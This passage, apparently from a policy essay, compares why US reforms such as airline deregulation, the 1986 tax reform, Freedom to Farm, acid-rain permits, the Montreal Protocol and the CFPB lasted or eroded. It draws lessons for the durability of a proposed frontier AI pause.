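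The attacks of September 11, 2001, were a harder test, because airlines suddenly needed public money and the government could set terms. Within two weeks, Congress provided $5 billion in direct payments and created a federal board to issue credit (Blair, *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines*). The pilots' union, ALPA, puts the loan guarantees at another $10 billion and complains that the aid came without meaningful protection for employees (*U.S. Airlines, Aviation Workers Praise Latest PSP Extension*).

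Congress asked more of airlines in 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel. It offered $32 billion in grants, which airlines and their contractors could spend only on pay and benefits, and up to $29 billion in loans, according to ALPA's *How the Unprecedented Payroll Support Program Saved the Airline Industry*. The conditions included a two-year cap on executive pay and a one-year ban on dividends and share buybacks (ALPA, 2026). The law also let the Secretary of Transportation require aided airlines to keep serving places they had served before the pandemic. This was a limited and temporary return to public control of routes, but airlines still set their own fares.

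Airlines' financial distress in the 1930s helped persuade Congress to regulate routes and fares. In 2001 and 2020, Congress responded to distress mainly with cash. The airlines had no reason to prefer a regulator when they could get help without one. But the rescues weakened the reform in one respect, because competition disciplines a firm less when taxpayers cover its losses in a crisis.

Recent critics have attacked the law's results without praising the system it replaced. Mystal (2025), in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, blames the law for crowded planes, long delays and high prices, and dates the Democratic Party's turn to free-market policy from the day Carter signed it. But Mystal also says that the major airlines had captured the Board and used it to destroy smaller competitors. The Reason Foundation, which defends deregulation on principle and has no hubs or aircraft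 to protect, has a different complaint. Its *Airline deregulation* argues that Congress defined unfair practices too loosely, which has let the Department of Transportation gradually weaken the reform.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that deregulation lasted because flying became cheaper. Econlib reports that most disinterested observers consider deregulation a success. After inflation, fares fell about 2 percent a year in the decade after deregulation, slightly slower than in the decade before. A better comparison is between actual fares and the Board's fare formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates. In 2011, actual fares were 26 percent below the formula, a gain to passengers of about $31 billion.

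Borenstein and Rose then show that this figure depends heavily on how full planes are assumed to be. The formula is based on planes that are 55 percent full, but in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Spreading most of the cost over the extra passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 percent, which eliminates the gain. That correction probably goes too far, because price competition is one reason the planes filled up. They still see little reason to second-guess deregulation. Passengers' beliefs mattered more to its survival than the exact figure, and anyone could see that cheap tickets were available. But nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare, so low prices cannot have satisfied everyone.

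Another explanation is that the ideas behind airline deregulation had broad support. Its backers included Robert Bork, a conservative legal scholar, as well as Kennedy, Breyer and Ralph Nader, so neither party had much to gain by attacking it. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes the dispute over how much such ideas matter. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk emphasised reformers who drew on economists' research, whereas Peltzman emphasised economic interests. Ideas explain the law's passage better than its survival, since experts and politicians of both parties also admired the 1986 tax reform, which did not last. Peltzman's approach suggests one reason the airlines never campaigned to bring the Board back. Regulation had given them high fares but not high profits, so they had little to regain.

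Rebuilding a regulator is also politically difficult. A new board would have had to decide who kept which routes, and every large airline could have lost part of its network. The expense would have been small, since the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written shortly before the law passed, put the old Board's annual budget at only $22 million. But when the industry wanted a federal airline board in 2001, Congress created one in two weeks. Without an agency, individual airlines could not quietly obtain protection one request at a time. A determined Congress could still have restored regulation, so the shortage of firms and voters who wanted the old system back must explain much of the rest of deregulation's durability. We cannot tell from a single case how much each cause contributed.

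### What carries over to a pause

Airline deregulation removed controls, so airlines carried out the reform for their own profit when they cut fares or opened new routes, and it needed little enforcement beyond merger control. A frontier AI pause would impose controls that require companies to forgo something profitable, and officials would have to check continually that they had done so. A pause therefore could not copy airline deregulation in abolishing the agency.

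The Board disappeared on schedule unless Congress acted to save it, so delay in Congress favoured the reform. An expiry date on a pause would have the opposite effect, because delay would favour the pause's opponents.

Competition would also do less to break up the opposition to a pause. Deregulation let dozens of new firms enter the market and drove many of its former opponents out of business or into mergers. A pause would admit no new firms to the work it halted, and the leading developers would keep their staff, chips and income from existing systems. They might still come to value some of the restrictions. Noll and Owen observed that companies that had fought environmental laws in the 1960s later resisted changing them, because by then the rules were harder on newcomers than on established firms. But a cap set at the level of the strongest existing system would let weaker developers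 catch up, so it would protect the leaders from competition less than the Board had protected the airlines.

Removing the place where losers win favours is still good advice for a pause, but it has to be adapted because the agency must exist. Congress can instead limit the agency's power to grant exceptions and require any developer who wants one to prove that it is safe. The 1978 law used the burden of proof to make it easier for firms to enter the market, whereas a pause could use it to keep developers from resuming work. Federal preemption would also matter if states could otherwise authorise what Washington had forbidden.

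The airlines' experience with hubs suggests that former opponents of a law are less likely to seek its reversal once they have found a good business under it. During a pause, developers could still sell and improve products built on existing systems. But a hub loses value if the old rules return, while most of these products would remain useful after a pause ended, so they would give developers much less reason to defend the pause.

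The lesson about compensation applies most directly to an AI pause, because it holds whether a law adds controls or removes them. If supporters of a pause wanted displaced workers or suppliers to accept it, they would need to fund compensation in the law itself. Airline workers had a detailed right to six years of payments but received nothing, because Congress had left the funding to a later vote.

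## Why did tax, farm and Medicare reforms come apart?

Airline deregulation had support from both parties, but so did reforms that did not last. Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1986 by wide margins, and within four years it was raising the tax rates it had cut and bringing back tax breaks it had removed. In 1996, with praise from both parties, it ended subsidies that rose when crop prices fell, but it had restored them by 2002. In 1988 it voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and it repealed the expansion sixteen months later.

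### The tax bargain of 1986

The politics of a tax break are much like those of the sugar program. The people who get it gain a lot, and everyone else pays slightly higher rates to make up the money. The 1986 act tried to reverse this across the whole tax code by removing tax breaks and lowering rates. It cut the top rate on personal income from 50 to 28 percent, cut the corporate rate to 34 percent and reduced fourteen tax brackets to two. To pay for this, Congress abolished a tax credit for companies that bought equipment, which raised by far the most money. It also stopped most investors in tax shelters from deducting paper losses from their other income, and ended the lower rate on capital gains, which are profits from selling shares or property.

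Bishop-Henchman recalls in *Back to the Future?* that lobbyists had insisted a law like the Tax Reform Act of 1986 could never pass, but the House passed it by 292 to 136 and the Senate by 74 to 23. Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, credit its passage to President Reagan's popularity and the skill of two committee chairmen, one from each party. The House chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, kept the deduction for state and local taxes because the bill would otherwise have died in his committee. Congress also kept the most expensive tax breaks, those for employers' health insurance, pensions and mortgage interest. The Mercatus Center's *When are Tax Expenditures Really Spending?* concludes that Congress eliminated only the breaks with the weakest political support.

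Some economists expected the reform to fail. In the summer of 1986, Milton Friedman predicted that lobbyists would return, members of Congress would need campaign money, and old loopholes would reappear alongside new ones. James Buchanan argued in 1987 that the act was one stage in a cycle, as Conversable Economist's *Tax Expenditures a Way to End Budget Gridlock* (2012) recounts. In his account, politicians like to give tax breaks to particular groups, but each break leaves less income to tax, so rates on the rest have to rise. Eventually the rates are so high and the breaks so numerous that Congress removes the breaks, and it can then start granting them again.

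Congress undid the reform's low rates first. In January 1987 the Speaker of the House was already suggesting that Congress postpone some of the cuts. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised no new taxes, signed a law in 1990 that raised the top rate to 31 percent, and in 1993 Congress raised it to 39.6 percent. The 1990 law left the capital gains rate at 28 percent, so investors regained a tax preference when the top rate on other income rose. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Bush also pushed for new corporate tax breaks, though as Reagan's former vice president he might have been expected to protect the reform. Bill Clinton then used tax breaks to pursue social goals, because Republicans would vote for them more readily than for spending. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code since the reform, according to a presidential panel that Kamarck cites.

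### Which tax breaks came back

A count of changes doesn't measure how much of the reform was lost. *Trends in Tax Expenditures, 1985-2016* (Rogers and Toder, 2011) estimates the federal revenue lost to tax breaks each year as a percentage of GDP.

| Revenue lost, % of GDP | 1985 | 1988 | 1993 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tax breaks | 8.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Personal | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
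| Business | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

By 2010, tax breaks had regained a little over half of what they lost in the reform, but almost all of the rebound was in personal tax breaks. Business breaks had fallen by about half and were still near that level more than twenty years later.

Patashnik argues, according to Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of 'Reform'* (2010), that the people who gained from lower rates never became a strong enough constituency to stop highly motivated special interests from eroding the tax base. The figures support only part of this. Much of the growth came from credits for low-paid workers and for families with children, which go to millions of households. Rising health costs made the exemption for employers' insurance more expensive without any change in the law. The rate increases also automatically raised the value of deductions, since a $1,000 deduction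 saves a taxpayer $280 at a 28 percent rate and $396 at 39.6 percent. Lobbyists for particular industries won favours, but until 2010 these favours made up a small part of the total.

Businesses have done better since then. ITEP's *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025*, from a left-leaning research group, found that 706 profitable corporations paid 10.4 percent of profits in federal income tax, less than half the official rate of 21 percent. It was the lowest figure in more than forty years of the group's studies, and 114 of the companies paid nothing. Congress had added more breaks that year, including exemptions for tips and overtime pay and an immediate write-off for the cost of factories. CRFB's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026* covers the total cost of all tax breaks and notes that many of the new ones expire after 2028, when the people who benefit will have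 to ask Congress to renew them. The Mercatus Center counted 25 expiring provisions in the tax code of 1985 and more than 141 in 2010, so such appeals have become much more common.

### Why the tax bargain did not hold

The reform changed the tax code but left the same few committees in charge of it. Patashnik argues that Congress should have made new loopholes harder to create, for example through new budget procedures. This is reasonable, but it explains the return of tax breaks better than the increase in rates. Mehrotra and Bayer put more weight on the budget deficit, which grew from $150 billion in 1987 to $221 billion in 1990. The reform was supposed to raise only as much money as the old system, so it didn't help legislators reduce the deficit, which was becoming their most urgent problem. The public had little reason to object when legislators changed the reform. In 1990, 37 percent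 of Americans thought it had made taxes less fair.

Doernberg and McChesney, in *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform*, found that Congress reformed taxes increasingly often in the 1970s and 1980s. A cynical explanation, which Mehrotra and Bayer also discuss, is that legislators benefit from keeping tax breaks in doubt, because donors have little reason to contribute to a campaign to protect a break that is already safe. On this view, the 1986 act was never meant to last. Such motives are hard to prove, and legislators who sincerely wanted a simpler tax code could have produced the same series of reforms.

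*Will tax reform be stable?* (Oh 2017) offers an explanation that does not depend on lobbying. American law changes only when the president and majorities in both houses want to move it in the same direction. They are more likely to agree on moving a policy that is far to the left or right of most legislators than one near the centre. Oh assesses each part of a reform separately, because a later Congress can change one part and keep the rest. Taxing capital gains at 28 percent is far to the left by the standards of recent Congresses, and that provision did not last. The explanation fits the top income tax rate less well. Oh places a rate of 28 percent only slightly to the right of centre, yet Congress raised it twice in seven years. Legislators' views may have been different in 1990, or the deficit may have mattered more than ideology.

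Oh's point about parts applies to any reform that passes as a bargain. If Congress gave developers subsidies in exchange for accepting an AI pause, a later Congress could lift the pause and keep the subsidies.

### Farmers and falling prices

For decades before 1996, the government paid growers of major crops more when prices fell and, in return, restricted what they could plant. The Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act of 1996, usually called Freedom to Farm, was meant to end this arrangement. It replaced the price-linked subsidies with payments that did not depend on prices and would shrink over seven years, and it let farmers decide what to grow and how much. Growers stood to lose their protection against low prices, but few felt the loss at first because crop prices were high when the law passed and they received the new payments anyway.

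Then prices fell, and from 1998 Congress voted every year to give farmers emergency payments in addition to those already in the law. None of these votes repealed the reform, and each could be justified as a response to an unusually bad year, but together they restored much of the protection that the reform had withdrawn. The 2002 farm bill made price-linked support part of the regular program again. Landy and Levin (2007), in *Creating Competitive Markets*, write that Congress was eager to gain political advantage by reviving subsidies that most farmers and their trade associations liked.

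Kamarck points out that the reform did not cause the fall in prices. That makes its collapse more instructive, because prices will eventually fall under any farm law. The 1996 act required no sacrifice from growers while prices were high, so its apparent success in those years was little evidence that it could last. An AI pause could have a similar quiet period if it began when developers were not yet close to systems above the cap. It would not really be tested until one of them was ready to train such a system, or a foreign rival appeared to be.

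Landy and Levin partly blame the survival of the Department of Agriculture for the return of farm subsidies. Unlike the airlines, which had lost the board that regulated them, farm groups still had a department and committees whose job was to help them. The freedom to choose what to plant held up better, and Landy and Levin count it among the successes of the period. Farmers valued that freedom but disliked losing the subsidies, and over the next few years they largely kept the freedom and recovered the subsidies.

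Thirty years after the reform, federal support for farmers still rises in hard times. *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports the Department of Agriculture's December forecast that direct payments will reach $43.6 billion in 2026, up 51 percent on 2025 after inflation. That is about 30 percent of the net income that farmers expect to earn this year. The department's September forecast was higher, at $47.4 billion, according to *USDA forecasts lower farm income as production costs rise* (JC Post, 2026). Payments were $10.7 billion in 2024 and $57.7 billion in 2020, but the 2020 total included pandemic aid, so some of this spending had causes other than the failure of Freedom to Farm. Farmers' organisations also remain active. The American Farm Bureau Federation's web page for *Net Farm Income to Come in Below Expectations* invites readers to press Congress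 to finish a new farm bill.

### Sixteen months of catastrophic coverage

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 gave older Americans more protection against very large medical bills and added coverage for prescription drugs. Reagan agreed to it on condition that older people paid the whole cost. Everyone enrolled in the part of Medicare that covers doctors' fees would pay a higher monthly premium, which would raise about a third of the money. The better-off would pay the rest through an extra premium that rose with their income tax, up to $800 for the richest.

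Patashnik and Zelizer observe that even $800 was less than the insurance value of the new benefits, but Kamarck reports that wealthy retirees objected to buying coverage they already had. Both can be right, since a second policy against the same risk is worth very little to someone already insured. These retirees faced a real loss, and they were the most able to make themselves heard.

Their opposition alone would probably not have been enough to get the law repealed, because most older people owed far less than the $800 maximum. But opponents of the law falsely claimed that every older person would have to pay the full amount. Support then collapsed even among those on low incomes, who had the most to gain. About a year after passing the law, Congress voted by large margins to repeal it.

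People had some reason to believe the claim. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* explains that premiums were due immediately and the benefits came later, so retirees had not yet received anything to weigh against what they had heard about the cost. Everyone's monthly premium had gone up, which made a further charge more plausible. Government Executive adds that the government explained the law badly. A new charge tied to a person's income tax also easily passes Arnold's tests of visibility and traceability, but protection against a hospital bill that may never come passes neither.

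AARP had backed the law, but its endorsement did not secure its members' support. The Heritage Foundation's *The Last Time Congress Reformed Health Care* argued that interest groups' support mattered little once people understood the terms. Heritage had an interest in that conclusion because it was using the episode to argue against President Clinton's health plan, but the speed of the repeal supports it. An organisation can be a poor defender of a law if its leaders value the law more than its members do.

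It also mattered that those who paid and those who benefited were both older Americans. Campbell showed that Social Security had helped make this group unusually active in politics. In 1989, they used their influence against a program intended for them. When Congress added a drug benefit to Medicare in 2003, it made participation voluntary.

Opponents could attack an AI pause in the same way. People could keep using existing AI systems during a pause, but opponents could tell them that the government was about to switch those systems off. Because AI has over a billion users and a pause would have no visible benefit, supporters would need to explain before the law took effect who would lose what.

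### A mixed result in government purchasing

In the 1990s, the Clinton administration and Congress reformed how federal agencies buy things. The old rules were so strict in guarding against fraud and favouritism that the military's specification for chocolate chip cookies ran to 20 pages, according to Kamarck. The reforms largely abolished such specifications, let officials buy everyday goods by credit card without collecting three bids, and gave them more freedom to choose the best value. Suppliers who were good at using the old rules lost some of their advantage, as did lawyers who made a living by challenging contract awards.

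Patashnik thought the reforms had improved government purchasing but gave a mixed verdict on whether they would last. They had won over many career officials and created some new supporters, mainly technology companies new to government contracting. But the older interest groups remained, and he regretted that the reforms had not put the lawyers who handle bid protests out of business, as deregulation had done to some airlines. Members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a purchasing scandal than from praising a good purchase, and officials knew it. By 2010 Government Executive was reporting that occasional scandals had brought new regulation.

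Kelman, who had led the reforms as head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, wrote in a review of Patashnik's book that it was hard to disagree with even a sentence of the analysis. He had more reason than most to insist that the reforms had taken hold, so his agreement carries some weight, though it was easier to give because Patashnik had also said that the reforms worked. If both are right, good results do not guarantee that a reform lasts, because officials who save money on a thousand purchases attract less attention than one who misuses a credit card.

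A regulator enforcing an AI pause would face the opposite temptation, to grant exemptions too readily. Few people would notice when its staff refused an exemption that would have led to disaster, but developers could publicise every useful product they were not allowed to build.

### Four questions about each law

The table compares the four reforms on points that Patashnik's work suggests should matter. The answers about investment involve the most guesswork.

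| | Did opponents stay organised? | Did they keep access to decisions? | Did anyone invest in reliance on it? | Were benefits visible early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax reform, 1986** | Yes | Yes, through the same committees | Little | Rates fell quickly, but the public gave little credit |
| **Freedom to Farm, 1996** | Yes | Yes, through Congress and the department | Some, in farmers' choice of crops | To farmers, while prices were high |
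| **Medicare, 1988** | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | No, premiums came first |
| **Procurement, 1990s** | Mostly | Partly, since Congress closed one forum for protests | Some, by new technology suppliers | To officials, but hardly to the public |

All four conditions favoured airline deregulation. Many of its opponents merged or went bankrupt, the board they had relied on shut down, the surviving airlines built hubs, and passengers could see cheap fares. The procurement reforms did better than the tax and Medicare reforms on investment and access, and they kept more of their substance. Patashnik's theory predicts this pattern. But the comparison can't show which conditions mattered, because all four were favourable for airline deregulation and most were unfavourable for the other reforms.

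The Medicare law failed fastest and had the longest wait for benefits relative to how long it lasted, which suggests that timing matters. Social Security complicates this, because it also collected money first but survived. Its taxes fell on workers rather than on retirees who already had their own coverage, and Congress started pensions earlier than planned, before opposition could build. Late benefits seem to endanger a reform mainly when the people paying are organised and doubt that they will gain.

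Patashnik also knew how each reform turned out before he chose and described it, and hindsight can easily influence the answers in the table. Taxpayers saw lower rates soon after the 1986 act. A historian would probably list that as an early, visible benefit if the act had survived, but is more likely to say that people hardly noticed, given that it eroded.

Bad luck is another possible explanation. Large deficits hit the tax reform and low prices hit the farm reform, and either law might have lasted longer in easier times. Airline deregulation survived a terrorist attack and a pandemic, but by then it was more than twenty years old, while the tax and farm reforms met their first serious shock within a few years.

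Scholars who have studied several such reforms disagree about how far their findings generalise. In the closing chapter of Landy and Levin's book, Peter Schuck found that politics pervaded every case but that the cases otherwise differed greatly. Landy and Levin draw firmer conclusions from the cases, including that it is useful to abolish agencies that obstruct a reform.

The finding that opponents stayed organised in every failure is also limited evidence of why the reforms failed. Most groups that lose a fight in Congress keep their offices and lobbyists, so opponents would also have stayed organised after many laws that lasted. Unlike these four reforms, a frontier AI pause would limit what a single industry may make or sell. It would also leave developers rich, organised and in regular contact with Congress. To judge its chances, we need to know whether other limits on an industry have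 survived when their opponents kept those advantages.

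## Which lasting limits on an industry found defenders?

American power companies, chemical manufacturers and banks all stayed rich and well organised after governments limited what they could do, but the limits have had very different histories. Governments have tightened the ozone treaty repeatedly since 1987. Power plants have cut their sulphur emissions by more than 90 percent since 1990, although the permit market that Congress designed to achieve this has collapsed. The federal agency that polices consumer lending still existed at the start of 2026, but its acting director was trying to dismiss most of its staff.

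The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind many such laws "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Melnick applies the idea to environmental law and concludes that the bootleggers are usually junior partners. They do not start the campaign for a law, and they cannot sustain the law for long once the Baptists lose influence. He also warns that a firm may profit from a law without being the reason it survives.

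### Acid rain and the value of a permit

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants causes acid rain, often far downwind. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress capped power plants' emissions at about 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, describe how the cap worked. It applied to the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 from 2000, nearly every fossil-fuelled unit in the country. The government gave their owners permits called allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants measured their emissions continuously, and owners paid a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without an allowance.

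A plant that received 10,000 allowances and emitted 7,000 tons could sell the other 3,000 or save them for a later year. At the 2004 auction price of $273 each, they were worth about $800,000, but only because the cap made allowances scarce. If Congress had repealed the cap, nobody would have needed them, so companies with saved allowances had a reason to defend it.

Congress could have sold the allowances, but the power companies would have fought hard against a sale. Joskow and Schmalensee report that people expected the allowances to be worth a total of about $5 billion a year, so legislators had a lot to hand out. The statute, which EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015) reproduces, gave listed plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio a total of 200,000 extra allowances a year until 1999. Companies kept receiving allowances for old plants they had closed but generally had to buy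 them for new plants. Once the national cap applied, Congress could win support by moving allowances from one company to another without permitting more pollution.

The program worked better than its sponsors had expected. Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. About a third of the early reductions were luck, because railroad deregulation had made it cheap to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. Schmalensee and Stavins put the program's annual costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion and its annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefits were to human health, from a fall in fine particles that Congress had not been thinking about in 1990, and the people whose lives the program saved had no way of knowing that it had saved them.

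### How the permits lost their value

Congress had written the cap into the statute and given EPA no power to lower it. By the late 1990s, health risks clearly justified deeper cuts. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in March 2005. Two months later EPA tried to get the same result by regulation. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule set emission budgets for states in the eastern half of the country at 50 percent of their plants' allowances from 2010 and 35 percent from 2015. Companies could use saved allowances under the new rule, so the price of allowances rose in anticipation. Hurricanes and a breakdown in coal deliveries pushed it up further, and in 2005 it passed $1,200 a ton.

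North Carolina sued because the rule allowed upwind plants to buy allowances instead of cutting the pollution that drifted into the state. Several power companies also sued, arguing that EPA had no authority to reduce the number of allowances in circulation or to base the states' budgets on them. In *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit accepted North Carolina's objection to the trading scheme, agreed with the companies that the sulphur budgets were arbitrary, and threw out the whole rule. EPA had explained that it wanted to keep the existing allowance program viable. The judges thought this might be a valid goal, but the relevant section of the Act did not mention it. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

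The court later let the rule stay in force while EPA wrote a replacement. The replacement, which EPA finished in 2011, gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading between states. A plant could no longer meet the tighter limit by buying a permit from the other side of the country, so demand for the old allowances disappeared. Prices collapsed at the annual auctions where EPA sells a small share of the allowances. The 2010 and 2011 prices come from EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction* and *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction*, and the others up to 2012 come from Schmalensee and Stavins.

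| Auction | 2004 | 2005 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price per ton** | $273 | $703 | $390 | $70 | $36.20 | $2.00 | $0.56 | $0.01 | No bids |

EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) lists a single bidder, J. M., who bought 250,000 allowances for $2,500. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) records no bids. Companies that had saved allowances had no claim to compensation, because Congress stated in the 1990 law that an allowance is not a property right and that the government may limit or end it.

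When Patashnik published *Reforms at Risk* in early 2008, allowances were still selling for hundreds of dollars. His argument that investment protects a reform held for Congress, which never repealed the program. Companies with saved allowances could lobby Congress to protect the market, but they could not lobby a court, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration appealed the ruling. The power companies' lawsuit also suggests that allowance holders can be unreliable allies. They had reason to defend the number of tons their allowances covered, which could mean opposing a tighter cap as well as repeal.

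The reductions in pollution outlasted the market. Power plants emitted 0.60 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2024, 88 percent less than in 2010, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). By then many plants had installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas, and cheap natural gas had driven many others out of business. Later pollution rules had also taken over much of the cap's role in limiting emissions. The 1990 cap is still law, but emissions could rise more than tenfold before reaching it.

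Emissions have recently started to rise. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that coal plants released 705,000 tons in 2025, 18 percent more than the year before. Demand for electricity is growing, partly because of data centres, and the Trump administration has kept some plants open past their planned retirement. In February 2026 it repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, after exempting 71 plants from them. EPA updated a spreadsheet of each plant's emissions about every three months until 2025, when it stopped without giving a reason. Reilly's newsroom needed a former EPA employee's help to extract the numbers.

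### Ozone and the market for replacements

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Producers resisted limits for about a decade. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to end it by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

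DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. By then CFCs were ordinary commodities that many companies could make. The replacements cost more and were harder to produce, so a company with a strong research laboratory could expect fewer competitors. But hardly any customer would pay extra for a replacement while CFCs were still on sale, so only a ban could create the market. A gradual ban would also benefit producers by raising the price of the CFCs they could still sell as quotas shrank. American companies also feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their European rivals.

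Melnick reports that American CFC producers were slow to endorse the treaty and did so once they saw that they could make windfall profits from it. Congress later taxed those profits away. This fits his view of bootleggers as junior partners, since scientists and environmental groups had campaigned against CFCs for years before the producers changed sides. The producers did not resume lobbying for CFCs when Congress took the windfall. By then they had invested in replacements, which would have lost customers if CFCs had returned.

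The Montreal Protocol's trade rules widened its support among governments. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained them. Each new member therefore made it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out, and a manufacturer gained little by moving its factory to one of them. Poorer countries objected that they would be paying for a problem richer countries had caused. The treaty already gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to cover the additional cost of converting factories. China joined the next year and India the year after. The fund also pays for small ozone offices in well over a hundred governments, so each of them employs people whose jobs depend on the treaty.

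Some producers still broke the ban. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, though countries were declaring almost no production. Other researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Researchers didn't need the producers' own records, because anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air.

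Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments extended the treaty to cut them too, by 80 percent or more over about three decades. Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, already had newer refrigerants to sell in place of HFCs, and they supported the extension. Congress ordered an 85 percent cut by 2036 in a law that President Trump signed in December 2020, and the Senate approved the treaty extension in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. EPA gives existing producers and importers free, tradable HFC allowances, so they have an asset to protect as well as new products to sell.

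The HFC law now faces an administration hostile to most climate regulation. In 2025 EPA proposed to postpone several deadlines for makers of cooling equipment to switch to other refrigerants. EPA cannot suspend the production limits in the same way, because Congress put the schedule in the statute, which allows 60 percent of the baseline quantity in 2026. Manufacturers that redesigned their products in time for the original deadlines gain nothing from a delay, and some would lose sales to competitors that waited.

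The ozone treaty might have lasted without any of these defenders. Replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap, and a limit that costs little doesn't need powerful defenders. Only a few companies made most of the world's supply, and the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 had frightened the public. The HFC extension is better evidence that defenders matter, since it passed when most climate measures were dividing Congress along party lines.

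### Dodd-Frank and the protected agency

Two years after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2,300-page law that put new restrictions on banks, especially the largest. Most voters, including six in ten Republicans, wanted tighter regulation at the time, but Congress voted largely along party lines. Patashnik and Zelizer doubted in 2013 that voters would defend the law, because the benefits of a safer financial system are diffuse and distant. The banks remained very active, and in the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013, 280 deadlines for writing the law's rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61 percent of them.

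The law also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect people who take out mortgages, credit cards and other loans. Its designers expected attacks and tried to make the bureau hard to weaken. Most agencies must ask Congress for money every year, but the CFPB draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a fixed ceiling. A single director ran it for a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

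The rules for banks eroded first. Patashnik and Zelizer had cited a report that the industry wanted the law diluted rather than repealed, since some government oversight gave banks cover. In 2018, Congress diluted it by raising the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and by exempting most small banks from a ban on trading for their own profit. Sixteen Senate Democrats voted for the bill, which its supporters presented as relief for local and regional banks. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker supervision after 2018, though the bank's managers had also taken large and obvious risks. Congress did not restore the old threshold after the collapse.

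The CFPB's protections held for longer, but they had been designed mainly to stop Congress and the industry from weakening it. They were much less useful against a hostile president. Although Congress could not easily cut the bureau's budget, its director could decline to request the money, and in January 2018 President Trump's acting director asked the Federal Reserve for none for the next quarter. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the president may remove the director at will. A single director was supposed to make the bureau more independent than a commission would have, but after the ruling a new president could take control of it by replacing one person.

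The Supreme Court upheld the funding arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two. In a brief, trade associations for mortgage lenders, home builders and estate agents took no position on whether the funding was lawful, but warned the court against cancelling the bureau's mortgage rules. Lenders had built their software, contracts and legal defences around those rules, which is the kind of investment that Patashnik thought would protect a reform. That investment gave them a reason to want stable rules, but not necessarily a well-staffed agency to enforce them.

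In February 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop work, and in April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. The employees' union and several consumer groups sued, and a judge blocked the dismissals. In July, Congress cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, using a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had been losing money and so had no earnings from which to pay the bureau. A judge rejected this argument in December 2025, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The full appeals court had meanwhile agreed to reconsider the dispute over the dismissals. The bureau's founding statute remained in force throughout.

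Insulation therefore protected the CFPB only for a time. For most of its first fourteen years the bureau kept its funding and many of its powers, and by its own count it won about $20 billion for consumers. Spread over roughly 200 million people or accounts, that is about $100 each, and someone who gets a refund from a bank may never learn which agency ordered it. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the bureau might gain power by building a reputation as a consumer advocate. It did build one, but when it was attacked, those who went to court to defend it were mainly its own staff and existing consumer organisations.

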